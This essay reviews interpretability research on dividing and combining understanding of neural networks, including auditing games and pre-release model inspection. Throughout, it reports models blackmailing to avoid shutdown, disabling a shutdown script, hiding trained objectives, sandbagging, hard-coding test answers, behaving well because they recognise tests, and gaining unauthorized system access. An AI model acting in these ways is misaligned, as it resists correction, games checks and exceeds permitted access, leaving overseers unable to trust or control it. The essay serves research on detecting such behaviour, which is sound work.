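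None of these models is as capable as the strongest ones in use in late 2026. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives some evidence from a commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that teams should be careful about relying on names. The researchers strengthened each of several features related to desperation while the model was taking a test in which it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature made the model blackmail someone, although another had a very similar description. The feature that worked was connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it.

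Two features for the color green also had similar descriptions. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the color of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other didn't affect that answer, but it did change the model's answer to a question about green's numerical code on a computer.

Anthropic then tested whether a language model could tell such features apart. It assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, with only one feature in each group affecting a given answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank them. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only examples of text that activated each feature. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The experiment is small, preliminary and deliberately difficult. Still, it suggests that two researchers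 who both say they own "the green feature" might be responsible for quite different things, and would have to look at the features' connections to find out.

The possible connections between features are a bigger obstacle than the number of features. Qwen-Scope's autoencoders for the 27-billion-parameter model have about 80,000 features in each of 64 layers, or roughly 5 million in total. If these were divided among as many people as Linux has subsystem maintainers, each person would own about 5,000. But there are about 6.4 billion possible connections between the features of any two neighboring layers. Most may be negligible, but without modules nobody knows in advance which ones an owner can ignore.

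Researchers have worked less on grouping features than on finding them. Bushnaq and colleagues devised a way to combine pieces of weights into larger components, but they seldom used it and didn't tune it carefully. The method also misses pieces that work together at different positions in a text. Choi and colleagues grouped features in CLIP by the similarity of their directions, and got much the same groups from different runs. Features that point in similar directions are often about similar things, but they don't necessarily work together.

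## Experiments on whether explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole

Even if a company could divide a network into parts and had an expert on each one, the experts would still have to combine what they knew, or they could miss a connection like the library's shared holiday file. Before researchers can combine their explanations of a network, they need a way to tell whether each one is right.

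### What makes an explanation faithful?

In the 2019 discussion of evhub's post, Gabriel Goh said that a readable version of a network should be able to replace it with no loss of accuracy. He added that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. He wrote that exact agreement is nearly impossible because computers round numbers, but that his team wasn't interested in interpretable approximations either.

Researchers usually apply this kind of test to one part at a time. They measure the model's error in predicting text, *L*, in three conditions: with the part intact, with its output replaced by an average, and with its output replaced by whatever the explanation predicts. Then

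share explained = (*L* with average − *L* with explanation) / (*L* with average − *L* intact).

If the error is 3.00 with an attention head intact, 3.10 when its average output replaces it and 3.02 when the explanation replaces it, the explanation accounts for 0.08/0.10, or 80 percent, of what the head contributes.

Short explanations are easier to understand but tend to score lower on faithfulness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a study in which the circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. On the usual scale, a circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

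A perfect score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. If someone replaced Anna's calendar with a printed list of answers for this year's dates, the library would still run normally until January. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates whether an explanation is sufficient to reproduce the behavior from its mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the explanation and the network respond in the same way when someone changes a part. Adding a new holiday, for example, would show that the printed list doesn't work the way the calendar does.

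### A hundred good steps

Small errors build up along a series of explanations, as they do along Hardwig's chain of experts. Suppose an account of a behavior has 100 steps, each of which describes the network correctly on 99 percent of inputs. If the errors are independent and every error matters, the whole account is right on about 37 percent of inputs (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the whole account to be right on 99 percent of inputs, each step would have to be right on about 99.99 percent.

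This estimate is too pessimistic when many errors are harmless, as they were in the classification of finite simple groups. If only one error in ten changes the answer, the account gives the right answer about 90 percent of the time. The estimate is also too pessimistic when the steps fail on the same difficult inputs. In the extreme case, all 100 steps fail on the same 1 percent of inputs, and the account is right on the other 99 percent. Numerical errors can also partly cancel. If each step shifts a result by 1 percent, up or down at random, the typical total shift is about 10 percent (the square root of 100, times 1 percent), although the worst case is 100 percent.

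But the calculation can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that an early error doesn't make later ones more likely. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a language model with 18 layers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the parts of the model that process each token separately. Each of its 10 million features reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. When they ran the model with this substitute at every layer, errors at one layer gave the next layers inputs unlike those the substitute was trained on.

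The altered model's first choice for the next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. The researchers left out easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The figure would be higher for ordinary text, but 50 percent still falls far short of Goh's standard.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To rule out a failure, people need to know the worst that the unexplained part of a network could do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to calculate this for 151 very small networks. Each network reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

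The researchers worked out how the networks do it. Each has a single attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to any number as to the number one lower, and then copies what it attends to. Given 12, 40, 7 and 39, the head attends mostly to 40, somewhat to 39 and hardly at all to the others, so the network outputs 40.

With only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, a computer can check them all. That takes no understanding, but it quickly becomes impossible for larger networks. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write shorter proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure:

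| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into three paths, and check each by brute force | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for how two components vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. In an ordinary ablation, researchers set the unexplained part to something typical, such as its average, but here they set it to whatever would do the most damage.

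The leftover errors are especially important for people who want to share the work. A product of several matrices controls where the network attends. In this product, the preference for larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so "it attends to larger numbers" is a nearly complete description. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

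If each matrix had its own owner, every owner could give an excellent explanation of hers and the group still couldn't guarantee that the network worked. The researchers knew of no way to show that the errors don't accumulate except to multiply the matrices together, which means studying the combination directly. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small. The second condition, that interactions can be checked, can therefore fail even when people understand the parts very well.

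These experiments suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical errors instead of worst cases. Such arguments could be good enough for predicting how a network will behave on ordinary inputs, but they give less protection against an attacker who searches for an input on which the errors add up.

Better understanding did lead to better guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more accurate simplifications usually guaranteed higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that researchers have found by other methods. But these networks have one layer and do one simple task, so the result doesn't show whether the method would work for a language model.

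### Tracing how a model reaches one answer

Researchers have mostly tried to explain large models one answer at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. For each prompt, they held the model's attention fixed and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the model's. They then drew an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

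With the error nodes included, the substitute always gives exactly the model's answer on that prompt, because the error nodes correct for whatever the features miss. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right, and the researchers had to test their explanations by changing features in the original model.

To complete one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". They had used explanations of several parts together to correctly predict the effect of changing one part.

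However, the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt, and a weak one can decide the answer. They studied a model that Anthropic had trained, as an experiment, to have a hidden goal of pleasing flawed scoring systems, one of which supposedly favored chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Ordinary cooking features contributed more to this answer than the hidden-goal features did, but when the researchers suppressed the hidden-goal features, the model answered "vegetables". Someone responsible for the cooking features could have described the largest contribution correctly and missed the one that decided the answer.

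The researchers estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in those the graphs explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They warned that finding nothing dangerous in a search of this kind would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. The graphs also didn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added a method for this four months later.

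Other studies have measured how complete the graphs are instead of counting the prompts they explain. Two common scores run from 0 to 1. The completeness score gives partial credit for tracing a step back to features instead of error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only paths that researchers can trace all the way through features.

| Graphs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
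| Ameisen and colleagues, 18-layer model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| A later automated method, two circuits for naming capitals | 0.83 | 0.53 |

The second row comes from *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, which scored simplified graphs for different prompts, so the difference between the two rows doesn't measure progress. Both rows suggest that researchers can account for most individual steps but often can't trace how they connect the prompt to the answer.

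Ameisen and colleagues also tested mechanistic faithfulness by making the same change to the model and to its substitute and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries didn't solve this, and they worsened the errors in the size of the effects. Adding more features, each with its own owner, might therefore improve the description of every layer without making the descriptions fit together.

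Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already knew. The small model GPT-2 has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had found neurons that favor later years over earlier ones. Goodfire's graph contained relevant features, but some were puzzling in isolation. The most influential feature for one answer responded to later years in ordinary text, but when measured alone, it could promote the year 62 even if the war had started in 90. Goodfire suspects that the measurement missed how features work together in the whole model. Goodfire also chose the features from a single prompt, so a larger sample might have given a clearer picture.

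Some evidence suggests that the traced mechanisms don't depend on one way of dividing the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated one of Anthropic's case studies with the model's own neurons in place of transcoder features and got similar results. That should make it easier for teams with different tools to compare their explanations.

### When other parts make up for a missing one

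Ablation can fail to show what a part does, because later parts may compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three attention heads that copy the right name, Mary, to the end. When they ablated all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads copied the name instead.

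Two years later, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda ablated single attention heads in several families of models as they processed ordinary text. Later parts of the model often restored some of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded what was lost. One cause was that language models rescale their activations before producing an answer, so removing one contribution makes the others larger. This alone could restore up to 30 percent of a head's direct effect.

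Transcoder features are similarly redundant. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in the model Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed one at a time.

A programmer can run into the same problem. Suppose Anna switches off the calendar to find out what depends on it, and the notices still go out on the right days. She might conclude that nothing depends on the calendar, when the notices module actually uses an old copy whenever the calendar doesn't respond. The library fails only when someone later deletes the old copy too. Anna could have found the backup by searching the code for every call to the calendar. Researchers can't search a network for backups that easily, and testing combinations soon takes a lot of computation, since even a hundred components form 161,700 groups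 of three.

### When narrow training changes distant behavior

Training can also connect behaviors that seem unrelated. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI. Yet when the researchers asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes produced dangerous advice or claims that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

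In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant gave the same answers. A model trained on these examples didn't show the broader change, so the flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it.

In the library's software, this would be like changing the wording of the notices and finding that the calendar now listed holidays that don't exist. Software sometimes breaks this way, usually because two modules share a file, a setting or a piece of memory. A programmer can compare the code before and after the change, see which lines changed and trace their effects, but after training, any of a network's weights may have changed.

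Researchers at OpenAI later found something like the shared file: a feature linked to morally dubious characters in fiction and other texts. They found it by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after similar training. Strengthening the feature made an ordinary model give harmful answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior also reversed most of the damage. This case is encouraging for repair because people traced a distant effect to a part they could describe and then corrected it.

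But they knew what to look for only because Betley and colleagues had asked the model about subjects other than code. A code owner responsible only for programming ability would have tested the model's programming and found the change she expected. Networks have no list of dependencies that shows where to look, so people have to test behavior far from the part they meant to alter every time they train the model further.

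### How much do people have to explain?

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how complete an explanation has to be. Greenblatt thought an explanation of a large model should account for about 99 percent of its performance. By his rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98 percent of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics would predict text no better than the weaker GPT-3.5. An explanation that captured 90 percent might therefore cover only abilities that older and safer models already had.

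Nanda found this point compelling but didn't accept the threshold. He argued that most of the difference that mattered for safety came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 was right and GPT-3.5 was wrong, not from GPT-4 being slightly better at every word. Researchers might be able to explain those places without explaining everything else. He agreed that the threshold would be much higher, perhaps 99.9 percent, for anyone who wanted to list every feature to prove that none of them was deceptive.

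The best results at the time were far below either figure. Nanda's example was an attention head in GPT-2 that mainly stops the model from repeating words from earlier in the text. His students' explanation recovered 77 percent of the head's contribution, and a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40 percent. They hadn't found any case where the head mattered for another reason, so Nanda thought some of the shortfall might come from clumsy ablations. Buck Shlegeris, another participant, saw no reason to assume that and suspected the explanation was wrong in some important way.

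Greenblatt also considered a case in which researchers had translated all of a network into an enormous program whose variables made sense and whose every piece a person could follow. Even then, he doubted that they could rule out deceptive behavior arising from unforeseen interactions, unless the program was very cleanly organized. He thought it could be much easier to find evidence that a model was deceptive than to show that it wasn't.

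A commenter, johnswentworth, proposed that researchers instead look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some part of a network's behavior. They could then ignore everything else when studying that part, even before they could fully explain it. This would give the network something like an interface. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that the field was already trying to do this, and that the hard part was finding a small set that determined close to 99 percent of the behavior.

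A later result supports Greenblatt's suspicion of high average scores. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model's computation, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the model's most likely next words. An explanation of that part could score well on ordinary text while leaving out whatever produces unlikely answers. Greenblatt's demand is therefore reasonable, and perhaps too weak, for ruling out dangerous behavior. It is too strict for repairing a model, since the researchers who reversed emergent misalignment had explained far less than 99 percent of theirs.

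### Are networks too complex to explain from the bottom up?

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that trying to explain neural networks through their parts is a mistake. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, they write, and researchers want an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model wouldn't need to be so large. They think any summary that short would leave out the edge cases, where the risks often are.

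Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a DeepMind team that spent months finding components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for a single task. When the researchers changed the format of the task slightly, those components did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their abilities after researchers remove entire layers. They take this to mean that the organization of the parts matters much more than any single part.

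Hendrycks and Hiscott assume a single reader in their argument about length. As with Linux, a group could use an explanation millions of pages long, including the edge cases, if its members could divide it and check how the sections fit together. The evidence from leftover errors and self-repair makes checking the fit look difficult, so their argument from interactions is stronger than their argument from length.

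Other researchers accept that networks are complex systems but draw a different conclusion. In an August 2025 review of circuit tracing by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology, which also studies mechanisms that nobody designed. Biologists study cells and organs rather than starting from subatomic particles, and they have learned a great deal that way about bodies they can't fully explain.

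Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something broad, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. This avoids having to combine thousands of small explanations. But researchers have to think of a property before they can look for it, and Anthropic's team had already defended bottom-up methods by arguing that guessing the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. The top-down approach also leaves the problem of edge cases, since a pattern that tracks honesty in a thousand ordinary conversations may fail in an unusual one. Researchers would have to test for that separately.

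## Audits of models by teams with partial understanding

Researchers can test any method of interpreting networks, bottom-up or top-down, by hiding a problem in a model and asking someone else to find it. The auditor only has to identify the problem, and may understand very little of the rest of the network. Audits therefore provide the most direct evidence on whether partial understanding is useful for safety.

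### The auditing game

Olah's team was playing an "auditing game" by 2019. In evhub's description, one researcher alters an image classifier, for example to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher must then work out exactly what changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong. Olah hoped that tools able to catch an opponent's planted faults reliably would also catch faults nobody had planted. evhub's post reports no results, and Daniel Filan, reviewing it about a year later, wanted to know how often the auditors had won.

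In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organized a larger game around a language model with a hidden objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Then they trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models. They trained it not to reveal this goal. The model that recommended chocolate in soup had received similar training.

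Four teams who knew none of this had three days to investigate. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get past the model's reluctance, and searches of the training data. Wiblin, summarizing his interview with Nanda, credits the success to the teams with sparse autoencoders. The training data may have mattered just as much, since it included the documents describing the flaws, and four teams are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

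### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A team can play a blind auditing game only once with each model, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the game repeatable by having an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, do the auditing. It used 56 targets built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Half the targets learned their behavior from 3,000 example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, with a stricter method used for half of each group.

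The auditor could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text for the target to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The target's guesses at what a user would say, prompted by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the target's answers, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
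| Reports from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. Five others, including the one in the last row, read or change the target's activations. On average, these five clearly beat plain chat on only one of the four kinds of target, those that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The auditor's success rate on these targets rose from 40.2 percent with plain chat to 46.9 percent with the internal tools. On targets that had learned from conversations and had the milder training, it stayed at about 34 percent. On the two kinds of target with the stricter training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points.

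Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although the task seems to suit them. Nanda says his team found them good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simpler methods at detecting a known concept. They did help with one target that was skeptical of laws regulating AI. The auditor identified this skepticism in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed it features for AI governance. With either of two text-based tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

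In another case, the target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems, which were a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might have made the connection, so these results may understate how useful the tools are.

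The experiment also bears on how to divide an audit among several people. The auditor noticed that a target was deferring to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 attempts when it had Petri's reports, and in 17 of 64 when it had chat alone. But with the reports, it recognized targets that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 attempts instead of 60, because it relied on the reports and explored less for itself. Suppose two auditors worked separately, one with the reports and one without, and then pooled their guesses. If their successes were independent, at least one of them would find the first behavior 74 percent of the time and the second 97 percent, compared with 64 and 94 percent for the better auditor for each behavior. Two auditors who each lacked something could therefore do better than one who had both sources, though someone would have to check twenty guesses instead of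 ten.

### When some of the models are innocent

Every model in AuditBench had something wrong with it, whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed faulty models with harmless ones. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A blue team of about the same size had to say which models were sandbagging and support its answers with evidence that a referee found clear.

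After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had flagged all three harmless models and missed a sandbagger. After another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models, it had classified two correctly. Random guessing would average two and a half. Methods that read activations did better than reading transcripts, but they also produced false positives, and the team found their results hard to trust.

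Training was better at fixing sandbagging than at detecting it. When the researchers trained the two sandbaggers on a single correct answer from a test, both showed their full ability on that test. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding ability. But the blue team could remove the sandbagging by training every model, without knowing which ones had the fault.

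Taylor and colleagues studied ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one blue team, which is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. A red team that tries to fool investigators may also produce harder cases than ordinary training does. But the false alarms are a reason for caution about the other games, in which an auditor lost nothing by suspecting a healthy model.

### What a clean audit is worth

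An auditor in AuditBench who has found nothing can be sure of having missed something. Someone examining a new model before its release doesn't know whether there is anything left to find. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and an audit finds such problems 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a problem is

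0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 percent,

which is a little under half of what it was before. For the hardest targets in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2 percent. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the chance from 10 percent to 8 percent. Both figures are too favorable for a real audit, because a winning auditor in AuditBench may have made nine wrong guesses, and with a real model nobody could say which of the ten was right.

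Nobody knows how often audits find problems that weren't planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary significantly with how researchers train a behavior into a model, and that a tool's benefit may not carry over to behaviors that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviors are easier to find because they come from a short, narrow round of training, whereas natural problems might develop more diffusely. The games are good evidence for preferring one tool to another on the same targets and for distrusting a tool that fails, but they don't give a success rate that a company could apply to its next model.

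### Looking inside models before release

Developers have also used interpretability on models of their own in which they had planted nothing. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its existing alignment tests found no misaligned behavior at all. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic recorded the model's activations for a prompt that told it that it was in a test and for one that told it that it was talking to a real user, and took the difference:

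*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real user).

They then subtracted *v* from the model's activations as it worked, which made the model less likely to treat the situation as a test. With this change, the rate of misaligned behavior was about 8 percent.

The researchers had identified one direction in the model's activations and knew little about the mechanism behind it. That was enough to show that the perfect score was misleading, which is a success for partial understanding. But the 8 percent doesn't measure how Sonnet 4.5 behaves in ordinary use. The method only partly corrected the problem, and changing activations can itself distort a model's behavior. In AuditBench, targets that the researchers had pushed toward honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have.

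For the system card of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features. Its researchers typically start from transcripts where a model did something concerning and look for active features, such as those for distress or suspicion of being tested. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts. The search is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or wording.

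In June 2026 they reported averaging the activations over a whole conversation turn before extracting features. In one example, a small model said that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 was 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. An AI judge asked to pick the right turn from ten succeeded 74 percent of the time with averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary ones.

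Teams don't always need to examine a model's internals to explain its behavior. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. They read its written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always allowed it.

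That approach works only if the model writes down its reasoning. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to develop and deploy methods for monitoring activations directly.

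A team can identify a problem before release and still not remove it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. Linux maintainers also leave some known faults unrepaired, but they can usually identify the lines of code that need changing.

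### A laboratory's division of labor

The Linux MAINTAINERS file assigns people to parts of the program. Anthropic's *Research* page instead lists teams by the kind of question they study, including alignment, interpretability, the limits of the models' capabilities, and effects on society. Within alignment, Anthropic separates training models from evaluating and overseeing them. None of these teams is responsible for a set of layers or features in the way that Anna is responsible for the calendar.

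This arrangement makes sense for a system that nobody has managed to divide into separable parts, because every team can examine the whole model in its own way. The disadvantage is that no team has an owner's knowledge of what a change would break, so developers who retrain the model mostly have to test the new version to find out.

Feature dictionaries are the closest thing to shared documentation. In a study that Anthropic described in November 2025, researchers borrowed a dictionary from an earlier project. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about chance. They traced the change to the model's attention and identified a single feature connected with refusal. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93 percent. The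 researchers didn't have to make their own dictionary, but the one they borrowed described a model that Anthropic had already followed with a newer Haiku.

Researchers also share tools. In October 2026 Anthropic released an improved "lens", a method for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. The release includes the code, ready-made lenses and a public demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Outsiders can use these to check a claim about the same model or to look for something the first team missed. However, a dictionary or a lens shows a newcomer only what a part of the network seems to represent, not the kind of reason recorded in the note about half-days.

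### Reading the difference between two models

When somebody changes the library program, Anna can read the altered lines. In 2019, Olah's team was working on an equivalent for networks, which evhub calls model diffing. Model diffing systematically compares two models in terms of concepts instead of individual weights. Developers could repeat the comparison during training so that an overseer could follow what the model was learning.

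Getting a list of the raw changes is easy. To give each AuditBench target its hidden behavior, the researchers added the product of two thin matrices to the model's weight matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million weights. *B* is 8,192 by 64 and *A* is 64 by 8,192, so together they hold about a million numbers, but their product can alter every weight in *W*. Anyone with both versions of the model can subtract one from the other and see exactly how much each weight changed. The result would be like a code change that edited every line of the program and had no comments.

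Researchers have had more success comparing activations. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), whose work Sheshadri and colleagues describe, compared a model's activations before and after narrow training and inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than they could by prompting. OpenAI's researchers found the feature behind emergent misalignment in a similar way. These are two of the clearest cases in which looking inside a model has helped, but both concern narrow training, which seems to leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Elias Kempf and colleagues (2026) tested comparisons made by an ordinary language model and reported that simple methods can be competitive here too. Unlike an empty code diff, an empty model diff doesn't prove that nothing changed, because the method may have missed a difference.

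Diffing is harder when a company trains a successor from scratch, because no weight in the new model corresponds to a particular weight in the old one. Some knowledge may still carry over. Olah's group found that many image classifiers detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the results, so researchers can look for the same arrangement in the next classifier. Methods probably carry over more easily than findings, since researchers can recalculate the difference between "test" and "real user" for every model.

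*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes this view, arguing that most insights into models very unlike future systems are not directly useful and matter mainly as evidence of which methods work. In a software company, this would be like losing most of Anna's theory of the calendar with every major release but keeping her debugging tools. The third condition, lasting knowledge, would then depend on how quickly people could rebuild what they knew.

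### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that models are too complex and messy for interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that no other approach will either. He still thinks that understanding 90 percent of a model would help with testing, monitoring and investigating incidents. Wiblin suggests that detecting 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time would help people cope. That would catch about 81 percent of the concepts' occurrences if all the concepts were equally common, so Nanda wants to combine several imperfect safeguards. Combining them helps less if they fail together, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

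One of those safeguards could be a probe, which measures how far a model's activations point in a direction associated with a concept. Probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 percent accuracy, even when the requests were worded to get past the model's usual refusals, and they require little enough computation to run on everything a model processes. An error rate of 0.1 percent would still produce many mistakes in a popular model, so probes are better suited to limiting harm than to preventing it entirely.

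Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse networks, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares today's partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. The programmer learns a little from each experiment, but the overall picture may be misleading. After switching to a proper debugger, the programmer suddenly notices many wrong assumptions. Gao also argues that people can't tell when a fix they don't understand will stop working, such as when they change settings until a broken program runs again.

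One of Nanda's own examples supports Gao. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when someone asked how to get there, it gave train directions to Rome. The edit passed the obvious tests and seemed to have replaced one fact with another, but later work showed that it had only drowned out the old fact and had damaged answers to unrelated questions. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model might say Rome.

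Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of an explanation's quality. A commenter on the essay doubts that the goal is attainable, because no human could hold all the detail of a large model. A group could divide up the detail, but the commenter adds that answering even one question with certainty requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer, and dividing the work doesn't remove that problem. A mathematician in the same discussion asks whether people might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data and still have no explanation that covers all of it, in which case a company could have an expert on every kind of input but no way to combine their knowledge.

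In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It also does basic research on how models think and generalize. Lindsey's reasons include the recent incidents and the declining value of reading models' written reasoning. These are good reasons to put urgent work first, but they don't show whether full understanding is possible.

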